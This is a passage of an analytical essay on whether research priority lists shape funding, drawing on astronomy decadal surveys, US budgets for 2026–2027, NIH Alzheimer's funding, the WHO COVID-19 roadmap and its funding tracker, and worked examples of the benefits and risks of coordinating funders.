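Both of the top large projects from the 2010 survey now exist, which is a much better record than any the mappings of health research found. The Roman telescope launched on 30 August 2026, and NASA announced that it was ahead of schedule and on budget. That is true of the schedule and budget NASA adopted about ten years after the survey, but the telescope launched six years later than the survey had planned and cost about two and a half times as much.

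Inflation explains at most a third of the increase. Prices have risen by about half since 2010, which would turn $1.6 billion into $2.4 billion. Dnews, a Greek news site, puts the final cost at about $4 billion. NASA also built a more powerful telescope than the survey had described. In 2012 it accepted a larger mirror that an American spy agency no longer needed, and it later added an instrument for photographing planets around other stars. The Webb telescope's overruns also delayed Roman by using up money that the committee had expected to be available.

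The Rubin Observatory in Chile released its first images in June 2025. NSF had planned to start the observatory's ten-year sky survey early in fiscal 2026, according to NSF's *Major Facilities*. In an April 2026 letter to Congress, the American Astronomical Society (2026) still described the survey as about to begin.

The wait for giant ground telescopes has been much longer. The 2000 and 2010 surveys both recommended one, and Astro2020's top priority on the ground was a share in two of them, the Giant Magellan Telescope in Chile and the Thirty Meter Telescope, planned for Hawaii. NSF would need $1.6 billion, more than six times the $251 million that Congress gave it for all major construction in fiscal 2026. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), outside experts warned in a December 2024 report that even one of the telescopes could dominate NSF's facilities budget and damage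 other research.

NSF eventually chose the Magellan telescope, which had private backing. Physics World reported that it was already 40% complete when NSF approved it for final design in June 2025. NSF said it dropped the Thirty Meter Telescope because of the "unaffordability" of funding two multi-billion-dollar projects, according to Civil Beat's *Funding Cuts May Doom the Long Stalled Thirty Meter Telescope* (2025). The survey committee had known that NSF's construction budget was small but had hoped that Congress would enlarge it.

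The plan for the Habitable Worlds Observatory, which would look for signs of life on Earth-like planets, is more cautious. Astro2020 recommended a programme to develop the technology before NASA starts building the telescope, which the committee expected to fly in the early 2040s, SpaceNews reported. Its estimated cost is nearly seven times NASA's astrophysics budget for fiscal 2026, so the early work will probably determine whether the project is affordable.

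P5's record is also mixed. The 2014 panel wanted 20–25% of the particle physics budget to go to construction instead of 15%. It supported upgrades to the Large Hadron Collider in Europe, which are under way, and new searches for dark matter, one of which has published results since 2022. It also told the field to turn its planned American neutrino experiment into the larger, international project now called DUNE. Workers have finished digging DUNE's caverns, but its estimated cost has more than doubled. In 2023, P5 made finishing such projects its highest priority in any budget scenario.

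The clearest failure is CMB-S4, which would have used telescopes in Chile and Antarctica to study radiation from the early universe. Two coordinated exercises had recommended it within two years of each other, and P5 had ranked it first among new projects, but NSF and the Department of Energy cancelled it. In its letter, the American Astronomical Society expresses disappointment at the cancellation and asks Congress to support smaller experiments in the same field.

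### Whether the surveys caused the funding

Nobody knows what NASA would have built without the 2010 survey. NASA and the Department of Energy were already planning a space mission to study dark energy, which makes the universe expand faster, and the committee based Roman partly on one of the designs for that mission. Charles Simonyi and Bill Gates had given $30 million to Rubin by 2008. A decadal survey can match later spending well because it chooses among projects that their supporters have been preparing for years, just as existing research can shape a health list.

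A project dropped from the list gives better evidence that the surveys affect funding. Two earlier surveys had supported the Space Interferometry Mission, which would have measured the positions of stars very precisely, and NASA had spent more than $500 million on it. The 2010 survey left it out, and NASA ended the project within months. Rising costs might have ended it eventually, but the timing suggests that the survey's omission was the deciding factor.

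The White House proposed cancelling the Roman telescope in three successive budgets, for fiscal 2019, 2020 and 2021, and Congress funded it each time. Its place at the top of the survey gave supporters a simple argument that did not depend on any one laboratory or state. But by then NASA had also signed contracts and employed people on it, so members of Congress had other reasons to keep funding it.

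### The budgets for fiscal 2026 and 2027

NASA must by law take the decadal surveys into account in its budget request, according to a House Science Committee hearing document. The White House's requests for fiscal 2026 and 2027 severely tested this requirement, because both proposed cutting NASA's science budget by almost half and NSF's budget by more than half. The table gives the figures in billions of dollars.

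| | 2026 request | 2026 final | 2027 request | 2027 House committee | 2027 Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, total | 18.8 | 24.4 | 18.8 | 24.4 | 24.9 |
| NASA science | 3.9 | 7.25 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| NSF | 3.9 | 8.75 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.8 |

Congress rejected most of the cuts for 2026. The Senate passed the final bill 82 to 15, according to Astronomy's *Congress passes NASA budget, rejects Trump cuts* (2026), and the president signed it on 23 January 2026.

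The gap was widest for projects that were years from completion. *You just saved NASA's budget*, by the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space science, compares the request with the final bill. The White House asked for $3.3 million for the Habitable Worlds Observatory, and Congress provided $150 million. For Roman, which was almost finished, the figures were $156.6 million and $300 million. The White House also wanted to cancel the Geospace Dynamics Constellation, a set of satellites that was a top priority of the last two surveys in solar and space physics, but Congress gave it $100 million.

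Congress rejected White House cuts to missions that the surveys had ranked, but this is weak evidence of the surveys' influence, because Congress also rejected cuts to projects that no survey had ranked. It kept money for Terra, Aqua and Aura, three ageing Earth-observing satellites that were in orbit before the first decadal survey of Earth science in 2007. Members of Congress wanted to keep NASA's science budget roughly level, and most surveyed missions benefited from that. The money for the Habitable Worlds Observatory is better evidence of a survey's influence, because the project was at such an early stage that few jobs depended on it.

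The 2027 request followed the same pattern. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, compared it with earlier budgets line by line and counted 53 missions that seemed to face termination, including ten in astrophysics. He had to infer this because the document omitted most of them, and NASA didn't answer requests to confirm the count. Roman, two planetary missions close to launch, and projects connected with sending people to the Moon or Mars kept their funding. A mission's chance of surviving seems to have depended more on how close it was to launch, or whether it supported human exploration, than on its rank in a survey.

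LISA was among the missions at risk. Congress had given it $80.5 million for 2026, according to NASA Watch (2026), and the House committee proposed the same amount for 2027. *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reports that the committee also required that the Habitable Worlds Observatory get at least as much as in 2026. The Senate bill would double that project's funding to $300 million.

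However, the House committee treated two fields with decadal surveys differently. It would cut Earth science by 38.5% and planetary science by only 1.6%, according to AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists. Having a survey therefore can't explain why planetary science did better. The White House had also proposed cutting Earth science more than planetary science, and many of the missions it wanted to end monitor the climate.

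Congress can also withdraw support from a survey's first choice. The planetary scientists' survey gave the highest priority to bringing back the rock samples that the Perseverance rover is collecting on Mars. An independent board estimated in 2023 that this would cost $8–11 billion, and the final 2026 bill did not support the existing programme. Smith (2026) reports in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* that the Senate bill would revive the idea, but as a step towards sending astronauts to Mars rather than as a separate science mission.

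The final budget for 2027 was still undecided in mid-November 2026. A temporary measure was funding the government until 11 December, and The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026) said the next Congress would very likely have to settle the budget.

### When the money doesn't move

Even after Congress approves money for a project, the administration has to spend it. In February 2026, NASA's headquarters told its science directorate to pause work on 17 missions, many of which Congress had explicitly supported a few weeks earlier. The White House budget office then barred NASA from spending on several programmes until it submitted detailed plans. These included LISA, the Geospace Dynamics Constellation and a line of medium-sized astrophysics missions that Astro2020 had recommended. By April, the American Astronomical Society understood that work could resume,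 but it didn't know whether the money was moving.

An agency can follow its own preference, as NSF did with its two giant telescopes. In the report accompanying the 2026 bill, Congress told NSF to advance both, according to AIP. In its next budget request, NSF said it had selected only the Magellan telescope and that the project would be completed without further NSF money. Congress's instructions were for a final design phase, which costs much less than construction, and it hadn't provided the $1.6 billion that the survey called for.

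These instructions often appear in an explanatory statement attached to the bill. The 2026 Act gives that statement the same standing as a report from a joint House and Senate committee (U.S. Congress, 2026). Agencies usually follow such reports because they need the same committees' support the next year, but only some of the instructions have the force of law. An astronomy priority therefore has to be included in the agency's request, the appropriation and the spending plan every year until the telescope is finished.

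Astronomers work hard to get their priorities funded. The American Astronomical Society tells Congress that it relies on the surveys when arguing for funding, and its April letter asks for $9 billion for NASA science in 2027. The survey and this lobbying are better treated as a joint explanation than as rival ones, because members of Congress may take a society more seriously if thousands of its members have already agreed on what to ask for, and the survey would have less influence if nobody reminded Congress of it.

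### Alzheimer's research at the National Institutes of Health

NIH's priority list for Alzheimer's research comes with a yearly estimate of its cost. A 2011 law required a national plan for the disease, and the first version, in 2012, set the goal of preventing and effectively treating it by 2025. NIH held a research summit that year and has held one about every three years since. Experts at the summits recommend research, and NIH staff turn the recommendations into milestones. Each milestone specifies a piece of work, a target date and what would count as success. NIH then issues themed funding calls for the work.

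Under a law passed in December 2014, NIH also estimates each year how much additional money it needs to pursue the milestones. The estimate goes to the president and Congress without the usual changes by the White House budget office. Members of Congress can put this figure directly into a bill, and very few priority lists in health come with one.

NIH spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias grew from about $0.6 billion in fiscal 2015 to about $3.7 billion in 2023. Over the same period, NIH's total budget grew from about $30 billion to $47 billion. If dementia research had only kept pace with the total, it would have reached about $1 billion:

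0.63 × (47 / 30) ≈ 0.99

Dementia research therefore received about $2.7 billion a year more than it would have if its funding had followed the rest of NIH. As in the comparison between listed and unlisted questions, the rest of NIH serves as the unlisted group. The difference shows that dementia research received special treatment, but not whether the milestones, the yearly estimate or political pressure was responsible.

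Lobbying clearly had a large effect on funding. The Alzheimer's Association and its political arm campaigned for both laws, so the yearly estimate is partly a product of lobbying. In December 2015, before the system was fully in place, Congress added $350 million for fiscal 2016, an increase of more than half. NIH's first yearly estimate, for 2017, had come out that summer and may have encouraged Congress, but the campaign for more money was much older.

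The yearly figures are stronger evidence that the estimates influenced the size of the increases. For fiscal 2018, NIH estimated that it needed another $414 million, and Congress added that amount. The estimate and the increase matched again in 2022 and 2023. Congress is unlikely to have arrived at these sums without the estimates. In other years it used its own judgement. For 2019, NIH estimated that it needed another $597 million and received $425 million. For 2024, it received another $100 million, less than a third of its estimate.

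The National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, has sent a similar estimate past the White House budget office since the 1970s, and Congress regularly gives it less than it asks for, so an estimate doesn't produce rapid growth on its own. Dementia research most likely grew because campaigners, an ageing population and sympathetic members of both parties created the willingness to spend, and Congress used the estimate to decide how much to spend. The milestones probably had more influence on which studies NIH paid for than on total spending.

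The yearly increases continued for nearly a decade, but like telescope funding, they depend on annual appropriations. Congress raised NIH's total budget by $415 million for fiscal 2026, to $48.7 billion, according to the University of Washington's *Final FY26 Appropriations Bills Released* (2026). The White House then proposed cutting the total by 12.8% for 2027, according to Harvard.

Such rapid growth also meant that NIH had to find enough scientists to do the work. It did this partly by offering extra money to researchers with grants on other subjects if they added a study related to Alzheimer's. These grants resembled the kind that Myers thought was missing, because they let scientists try a new subject without giving up their old one. They also gave researchers a reason to connect their existing work to Alzheimer's, so some of the growth may reflect a change in how researchers described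 their projects. The funding did not produce the result that the national plan had promised. By 2025, doctors had drugs that modestly slowed the disease in its early stages, but no way to prevent it.

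## One list for many funders in the COVID-19 pandemic

When COVID-19 began to spread in early 2020, research councils, charities and ministries in dozens of countries each decided what research on it to fund. The World Health Organization (WHO) had no authority over their budgets, so it couldn't plan their spending the way NASA's is planned in a decadal survey, but it could give them all the same list of research priorities.

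### How WHO and the funders drew up the roadmap

After the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, WHO had already set up the R&D Blueprint, a strategy for starting research quickly when an epidemic begins. It also had a partner in GloPID-R, an international network of research funders that tries to coordinate their work between and during outbreaks. The network had 28 members and two observers, according to slides by its chair, Yazdanpanah (2020), in *2019 Novel Coronavirus Global Research and Innovation Forum*.

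WHO and GloPID-R held a two-day forum on 11 and 12 February 2020. More than 400 people took part, including scientists, funders, and government and company representatives. Working groups on nine subjects identified gaps in knowledge and proposed priorities, which the whole forum discussed and agreed on. WHO's scientific advisers reviewed progress on 2 March, and WHO published the list that month as *A Coordinated Global Research Roadmap* (2020). By comparison, the palliative care partnership had taken about two years to produce its Top 10.

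The roadmap's medium- and long-term priorities fall into nine areas:

- the virus itself, including how it spreads and how to test for it
- its animal origin, and how to stop it passing from animals to people again
- epidemiology, such as who is most at risk and whether social distancing works
- the care of patients
- infection control, including protective equipment for health workers
- drugs
- vaccines
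- research ethics
- social science, such as how to help people accept public health measures

Each area has several sub-priorities, 44 in all. Some specify a piece of work, such as a shared protocol for testing vaccines in several countries. Others are as broad as developing "innovative interdisciplinary science". WHO also set dates for particular tasks, expecting a shared protocol for drug trials in February 2020, rapid bedside tests by June, and findings on protective equipment by August.

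The funders promised less. At the forum, they repeated their existing financial commitments and agreed that the priorities would help them coordinate current spending and raise more money. The roadmap was therefore between a separate exercise and a coordinated one, because funders had helped to make it and someone would check what followed, but it had no shared budget.

### How the tracker sorted the projects

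On 3 April 2020, GloPID-R and the UK Collaborative on Development Research, a group of British funders, launched a public database of funded COVID-19 projects. Staff asked funders to fill in a spreadsheet or searched the funders' own databases for terms such as "COVID". One person read each project's description and assigned the project to one or more of the nine priority areas, then to sub-priorities where any fitted. A second person checked the result.

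The tracker mapped grants on a much larger scale than the study of children's cancer did, and while funders were still spending. The team published a review of the database about every three months. The last, *A living mapping review for COVID-19 funded research projects* (Bucher, Antonio and colleagues, 2023), covers data up to 15 October 2022. By then the tracker held 20,006 projects from 351 funders, with research taking place in 157 countries. Funding came to at least $7.4 billion, but amounts were available for only 62.3% of projects.

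The tracker best covers public and charitable research in rich countries. Nine funders in five high-income countries accounted for half of the projects. The team could get little information on research funded by the Chinese government, and none on research by companies, which matters a great deal for drugs and vaccines.

### Where the money went

Vaccines received the most known funding, $2.2 billion, but ranked seventh of the nine areas by number of projects, with 755. The areas with the most projects were the virus, patient care and social science. The average vaccine project with a known budget received $3.6 million, compared with $613,000 for drugs and $217,000 for social science.

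Animal and environmental research came last, with 143 projects and $41.9 million. Ethics had 302 projects and $60 million. Only 45 funders supported animal and environmental research and 82 supported ethics research, while the other areas averaged about 216 funders each.

A low total doesn't necessarily mean that funders neglected an area. Much of the ethics section describes work WHO planned to do itself, such as writing guidance, and many clinical projects deal with ethical issues that aren't their main subject. WHO also investigated the virus's origin directly. Bucher and colleagues still consider the shortage of animal research a real gap, because learning how such viruses reach people requires long-term work where the viruses are likely to emerge.

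Most funded research fell under the nine areas, but the match was much weaker for the sub-priorities. About 30% of projects belonged to an area but fit none of its sub-priorities. In social science the figure was 68%, partly because the tracker included research on education and the economy, which there was little reason to cover in a health roadmap. In vaccines, 60 projects worth $1 billion concerned candidates that were not in multi-country trials. The roadmap had no sub-priority for those candidates, so nearly half of the known vaccine funding fit the area but none of its sub-priorities.

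### What African researchers asked for

African researchers had doubts about how well a global list would suit them. The African Academy of Sciences used a survey and a workshop to ask researchers whether the WHO priorities applied to their countries. The researchers broadly agreed with the list but wanted to add questions about how to treat people who had both COVID-19 and tuberculosis, how to care for severely ill patients without an intensive care unit, and whether any traditional medicines might help. A second study, begun in May 2020 with British and international partners, extended the list to other countries with few resources.

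Two analyses of the tracker examined what funders did in Africa. *Funding and COVID-19 research priorities* (Antonio, Alobo and colleagues, 2020) used data from July 2020, and *Funding and COVID-19 research in Africa* (Antonio, Alobo and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis with data from July 2022.

| | July 2020 | July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects involving an African country | 84 of 1,858 (4.5%) | 786 of 17,955 (4.4%) |
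| Known funding for these projects | $22 million of $726 million (3%) | $267 million of $6.5 billion (4%) |
| African projects with a known amount | 32% | 39% |
| Funders of these projects | 12 | 75 |
| Funders based in Africa | 0 | 9 |

Africa's share of projects hardly changed, because the number of projects there and the number in the whole tracker both grew more than ninefold. Its share of the money rose from 3% to 4%, but that rise is too small to mean much when most of the funding amounts are missing.

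Whether 4% is too little depends on the comparison. Nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa, but the continent reported only about 2.5% of the world's COVID-19 deaths. Its true share was probably higher because many African countries did little testing. Lockdowns and disrupted health services also did harm that the death count doesn't include.

In 2022, 95% of the African projects fitted at least one of WHO's nine areas, but few addressed the priorities that African researchers had added. Antonio and colleagues found no projects on several of these added priorities, including treatment protocols for hospitals with little or no intensive care, and rehabilitation at home after a hospital stay. Checking only the WHO areas would have overstated how well funders were meeting Africa's needs.

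The tracker probably missed some local work. In June 2020, Antonio and colleagues found 72 trials in Egypt alone in a separate register of clinical trials, most of them sponsored by Egyptian universities. The tracker at that time contained no projects paid for by an African funder. Some of the missing projects may have dealt with local priorities, although the register did not show much research elsewhere in Africa.

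### Whether the roadmap influenced funding

Furst, Antonio and colleagues (2026) state in *Living mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens* that the roadmap influenced the allocation of resources. Several of them had worked on the COVID-19 tracker, and some belong to GloPID-R's research team. They know the funders well but have an interest in the roadmap's success, and their review doesn't compare what funders did with what they would have done without the roadmap.

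The close match between funding and the nine areas is weak evidence of an effect, because the areas are so broad and governments knew without a list that they wanted a vaccine. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund, supplied $1.2 billion through 11 projects, probably more than half of the known vaccine money. It was founded in 2016 to develop vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics, and would almost certainly have backed COVID-19 vaccines even if the February forum had never taken place.

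Spending on subjects missing from the roadmap suggests that funders responded more to what was happening around them than to the list. Nobody at the forum could have known about long COVID, the symptoms that persist for months after an infection, because the disease was too new. Funders went on to spend at least $292 million on projects that involved it, about seven times the known funding for animal and environmental research, which was one of the roadmap's nine areas. Mental health also attracted many projects, although the roadmap had no sub-priority for it. The comparison is rough, since a study of patients can cost more than a survey of bats and WHO did some of the animal research itself.

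The timing also limited what the tracker could do. The number of funded projects grew fastest between June and September 2020, but the team didn't publish its first review, with a full analysis of the gaps, until September. Funders could use the live database before then, and both funder groups discussed its data at their meetings.

The roadmap is more likely to have affected how funders and researchers organised their work. It gave the tracker a common set of categories, without which grants from 351 organisations would have been hard to compare. The African Academy of Sciences used the roadmap as a starting point. After the tracker showed how little animal research there was, GloPID-R set up a working group on the subject with a consortium of animal health funders, though the group still has to find funding for the research.

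### How funders can follow a list and still waste money

Furst and colleagues also write that poor design and coordination made many COVID-19 trials inefficient and limited their practical use, and that duplication was unavoidable. Bucher and colleagues similarly describe nationally funded projects that were too small to achieve their aims. Only 3.2% of the projects in the tracker took place in more than one country.

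A simple calculation shows why small trials are such a problem. Suppose that 10% of hospital patients die with ordinary care and that a new drug would reduce this to 8%. By a standard formula, a trial that has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, needs this many patients in each of its two groups:

Patients per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

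= 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,200

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, and 7.84 comes from choosing 80% power and a 5% significance level. The trial therefore needs about 6,400 patients. If 20 countries each ran their own trial with 320 patients, they would recruit the same total, but each trial would have only about a 9% chance of detecting the benefit. On average, about two of the 20 would detect it, and the rest would be inconclusive.

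All 20 trials would count as matches with the roadmap's priority on drugs. Grant mapping would show a well-funded area, even though doctors still didn't know whether to use the drug.

Researchers can combine the results of small trials only if the trials gave similar treatment and measured the same outcomes in the same way. The forum's participants therefore wanted researchers to use master protocols, which are shared plans that let many hospitals test one or more treatments under the same rules. WHO listed master protocols among its eight immediate actions and again under both drugs and vaccines. The roadmap also set an initial deadline of March 2020 for agreeing on a core set of outcomes that all clinical studies would report.

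By October 2022, the tracker contained nine projects on core outcomes, worth $2.2 million, the least money for any of the 44 sub-priorities. Bucher and colleagues accept that some of this work may have taken place within larger clinical projects or at WHO, but they think it should have been explicit, because researchers can't combine results across trials without it. They also mention a general lack of coordination outside a few trial networks that existed before the pandemic.

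The duplicated trials are therefore poor evidence that the roadmap had the wrong priorities. The roadmap identified the problem and proposed a sensible remedy, but nobody could enforce it. A national funder could agree that large shared trials were best and still pay for a small one at home, because its own scientists had applied and its government wanted quick results. To prevent that, someone would have had to know which trials were already recruiting and persuade the funder to send its patients and money to one of them.

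A single list also could not keep up with the pandemic. The priorities dated from when most cases were still in China, and the tracker's reviewers were still using the same nine areas in the autumn of 2022. The United Nations published a separate research roadmap for the recovery in November 2020, with 25 priorities on subjects such as social protection and the economy. About a third of the tracker's projects were relevant to it, but few concerned its priorities on macroeconomic policy and international cooperation. Bucher and colleagues recommend "living" roadmaps, which are revised as an epidemic develops.

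### The tracker after the pandemic

The COVID-19 tracker has since become part of a larger one, Pandemic PACT, which also covers research on other dangerous infections. Its team collects data on new awards every month and aims to publish a review every six months, or every three during a pandemic. A funder facing a new outbreak should therefore be able to see existing research from the start, instead of waiting for somebody to build a database.

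By 6 December 2025, Pandemic PACT listed 28,176 awards from 330 funders, according to Furst and colleagues. The awards were worth at least $25.9 billion, with amounts available for 76% of them. Between $19.3 billion and $20.6 billion went to research on coronaviruses. Research on unknown pathogens that might cause a future pandemic came second, with between $1.1 billion and $1.8 billion.

The ranges deal with the double counting that affected the children's cancer totals. If a $10 million award covers both Ebola and Marburg, the low estimate for each disease leaves it out and the high estimate includes all $10 million. The true amount lies somewhere between the two, and the range shows readers how uncertain each figure is.

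About 95% of the awards fit at least one of Pandemic PACT's 12 research areas. This is weak evidence for Furst and colleagues' view that funding has generally followed priorities, because the areas are about as broad as the roadmap's.

The new database is more useful for showing when funders act. New awards for mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, rose from $6.3 million in 2021 to $185.8 million in 2023, after WHO declared an international emergency in 2022. They fell to $11.8 million by 2025. Marburg virus received its lowest funding of the period in 2024, the year of Rwanda's first outbreak, although any funding response may appear in later data.

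Furst and colleagues suggest that funding sometimes increases before an emergency. Research on Rift Valley fever, which mosquitoes spread among livestock and people, grew steadily. They link this growth to WHO's 2024 decision to classify the virus as a high priority and to a 2025 outbreak in Senegal. A priority list could have contributed, but the disease was already on WHO's earlier list, and the outbreak gave funders a separate reason to act.

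Poorer countries still receive little of the money. Awards involving at least one research institution in a low- or middle-income country made up 8.8% of all awards and 5.9% of known funding, down from 11.5% and 9.0% in the previous review. The decline may be partly because the database now covers more pathogens and awards. Amounts are also missing for about half of the awards to poorer countries, and the tracker doesn't capture money that a lead institution passes on to partners. This affects British funding in particular, because many British programmes require the lead institution to be in Britain.

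### Proposals for a permanent platform

Before the pandemic, Beyeler, Fewer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Improving resource mobilisation for global health R&D* that global health needed more than lists and databases. They proposed a permanent platform to coordinate funders across many diseases. They were mainly concerned with new drugs, vaccines and tests for diseases of poor countries, and cited an annual funding gap of at least $1.5 billion for this work.

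They thought separate lists for separate diseases were part of the problem, because the lists compete for the same money and give funders conflicting advice. Even WHO's lists had surprising omissions, with tuberculosis missing from its priority list of antibiotic-resistant bacteria and influenza missing from the R&D Blueprint. Funding also depended heavily on a few donors. In 2016 the US government provided 47% of the money for developing products against neglected diseases, while low- and middle-income countries provided 3%.

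The proposed platform would have four jobs:

1. Build agreement on priorities across diseases, with poorer countries taking part.
2. Share information about current, past and planned research.
3. Track whether funders' spending matches the targets and priorities they agreed to.
4. Keep a portfolio of promising projects and connect them with funders.

The COVID-19 roadmap and tracker did much of the first two jobs and part of the third. The tracker showed how spending compared with the priorities, but the funders had set no targets for how much each area should receive, so nobody could say that a particular funder had fallen short. Matching projects with funders might have reduced duplication the most. If a national agency was about to pay for another small drug trial, the platform could have offered it a place in a larger one.

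Beyeler and colleagues would keep the platform separate from the bodies that provide the money. Funders may find it easier to trust advice from an organisation that isn't also asking them for money, but the platform would have to rely on persuasion, as WHO did in 2020. The proposal includes accountability for funders, but a critical report might be the only consequence for a funder that ignored the agreed priorities.

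The proposal came from a literature review, conversations with experts and two policy workshops, but nobody had tested it. GloPID-R, which Beyeler and colleagues cited as a promising model, had existed since 2013. Its members had seven years to get used to working together before COVID-19, yet many countries still paid for trials too small to give an answer.

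## When central coordination helps and when it harms

Funders who had agreed on the same pandemic priorities still funded many small, similar trials. A single body making the decisions could have funded fewer, larger trials, but it could also have put everyone's money into the wrong ones. Whether duplication or a bad central decision is the greater risk depends largely on how much funders know about each other's plans and how likely they are to make the same mistake.

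### What coordination can save

Lexchin (2010), in *One step forward, one step sideways?*, describes three results of poor coordination in research on diseases of poor countries. Several funders pay for the same work, nobody pays for some essential tasks, and each funder follows its own aims. He cites a proposal by the charity Oxfam for a single agency that could, among other things, record which chemical compounds had already failed screening, so that other laboratories didn't test them again.

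An invented example shows how duplication can reduce the benefit of research funding. Three funders each have £10 million and must choose between question A and question B. The table shows the benefit, in arbitrary units, of each £10 million spent on a question.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| First £10 million | 100 | 80 |
| Second £10 million | 40 | 40 |
| Third £10 million | 20 | 20 |

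A funder that ignores the others will choose A, because 100 is more than 80. If all three choose A, the total is 100 + 40 + 20 = 160. If one moves to B, the total is 100 + 40 + 80 = 220, so coordination adds 60 units at no extra cost.

This result depends on returns that fall steeply after the first £10 million and on funders who can't see each other's choices. If they instead chose in turn and announced their decisions, the first would pick A. The second would see that its money would add 40 if spent on A but 80 if spent on B, so it would pick B. The third would add 40 either way, bringing the total to 220 without a committee. Even if the three funders chose by tossing coins, the total would average 202.5, because they would all pick the same question only one time in four. Coordination helps most when funders think alike and don't know what the others are doing.

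A gap in funding isn't always a mistake. If the first £10 million spent on a neglected question C would yield 30 units of benefit, the best plan leaves it out, because a second grant for question A or B would yield 40. If C would yield 50, the best plan would include it. A list of neglected questions is therefore more useful to funders if it also estimates how much an answer to each would be worth.

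Funding can be far out of proportion to disease burden. Lexchin reports Jeremy Shiffman's calculation of what 42 major donors gave to fight 20 infectious diseases between 1996 and 2003. For each year of healthy life lost to the disease, annual donations ranged from $0.58 for acute respiratory infections to almost $2,500 for polio, a difference of about 4,000 times. The figures cover health aid in general, not only research. Polio was close to eradication, which may justify unusual spending, but a gap this large is harder to explain.

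A shared budget also forces the people making a list to leave things out. The committees behind the decadal surveys and P5 had to omit projects they would have liked to fund, whereas a group with no budget can add a priority without dropping another. When the budget is shared, advocates have to explain why their project is better than another, as well as why it is good.

Even funders with a single budget can avoid some of these choices. Ottaviani (2019), in *Resource Allocation across Fields*, compares two common ways to divide money among sciences. The US National Science Foundation sets each field's budget in advance, while the European Research Council divides its money in proportion to the applications from each field, so a field with 30% of the applications gets 30% of the money. The council doesn't have to decide how much chemistry matters compared with history, but a small field with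 an important problem can't get a larger share until more people apply.

Coordination also lets a field present politicians with a single request. A legislator who can't judge between rival telescopes may fund neither and blame the astronomers for disagreeing. An agreed ranking removes that excuse. Some of the benefit probably comes at the expense of other fields, though, and it would shrink if every field had its own ranking.

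### What a joint decision can lose

In a second invented example, three funders must choose between two approaches to the same problem. One approach is sounder, and each funder has a 70% chance of picking it. If they choose independently, nobody funds the sounder approach only when all three are wrong:

0.3³ = 0.027, or 2.7%

Now suppose they vote and all have to follow the majority. Nobody funds the sounder approach if two or three of them are wrong:

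3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, or 21.6%

The vote picks the sounder approach more often than any one funder does (78.4% of the time instead of 70%), but it also makes it eight times as likely that nobody funds that approach, because all the money goes to one answer. How much this matters depends on how many funders the sounder approach needs to succeed.

| Funders needed | Chance of getting them if funders choose independently | Chance of getting them under a majority vote |
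|---|---|---|
| One | 97.3% | 78.4% |
| Two | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Three | 34.3% | 78.4% |

Letting each funder choose independently is much safer for a laboratory study that one funder can afford, but a trial that needs all three budgets is more than twice as likely to be funded through the vote.

The advantage of independent choice also depends on funders making different mistakes, but funders often read the same journals and consult the same reviewers. Suppose that half the time all three funders follow the same expert opinion, which is right 70% of the time, and otherwise judge for themselves. The chance that all three miss is then 16.4% without a vote and 25.8% with one. If they always follow the same opinion, the chance is 30% with or without a vote, the same as with a single funder.

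Funders can end up in that position without formal coordination. Lexchin suggests that donors may imitate one another, especially large ones such as the Gates Foundation. In the late 1990s, annual spending on malaria research was as low as $84 million. The foundation put in $1.2 billion from 2000, and the head of the World Health Organization's malaria programme alleged that its growing dominance was stifling the diversity of scientists' views. He may have been right, but many of those scientists might not have been working on malaria without the money.

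A coordinator could avoid the problem by splitting the funders between the two approaches. If two funders back the majority's choice and the third backs the other approach, the sounder one always has at least one funder. However, the sounder approach then gets 1.78 funders on average instead of 2.35. The committee would also have to defend spending a third of the money on an approach that most of its members had rejected.

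Long plans risk lock-in. A funder acting alone can change course when an approach starts to fail, while one that has signed up to a joint plan has to persuade its partners. By then, people whose jobs depend on the plan will argue for keeping it. Independent funders also stick with failing projects, but they are less likely to all do so at once.

Central plans can also favour established groups, because the people who know a field well enough to plan it usually built their careers on its current methods. Lexchin quotes a complaint that none of the "global" public-private partnerships developing drugs for neglected diseases had a leader from a developing country or was based in a country severely affected by those diseases. Ordinary peer review can also favour insiders, but a newcomer can take a rejected proposal to another funder. In a field with a single plan, the newcomer may have no second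 chance until the next plan.

### The case for leaving scientists to choose

*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) makes probably the best-known argument against directing research from the centre. Polanyi compares scientists to people working together on a large jigsaw puzzle. If they divide up the pieces and work separately, few of their pieces will fit together, but if they work in sight of one another, each can respond when someone else's piece creates an opening. He argues that a director giving everyone orders would limit the group to what one person can see.

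Scientists coordinate by reading each other's results. Nobody knows in advance what their combined work will show, so Polanyi thought the person most competent to take each step should take it. He compared the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, with published findings in the role of prices.

He also wrote that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," arguing that planners can't foresee which research will be useful. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about technical uses of the theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, although the theory was forty years old and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

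The story is good evidence against choosing basic physics by its expected uses. But once scientists knew roughly what they were trying to build, a tightly directed research programme produced the bomb. Polanyi accepted that scientists might turn to public tasks in an emergency, and he explicitly excluded from his argument the large amount of research done in industrial and government laboratories. His argument is therefore stronger for research that aims at understanding than for research to tell patients which of two treatments works better.

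Polanyi wanted funders to give grants to the scientists and subjects that scientific opinion judged most promising, not to spread money at random. He argued that no scientist can assess all of science, but each can assess neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements produce a common standard from astronomy to medicine. He admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work, but thought this was worth accepting to keep out cranks.

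Polanyi thought it doesn't matter whether the money comes from a few funders or many, as long as grants follow scientific opinion. But the second worked example shows that funders who all follow the same opinion will all miss the sounder approach whenever that opinion is wrong. Having many funders reduces this risk only if some are willing to disagree with the prevailing opinion.

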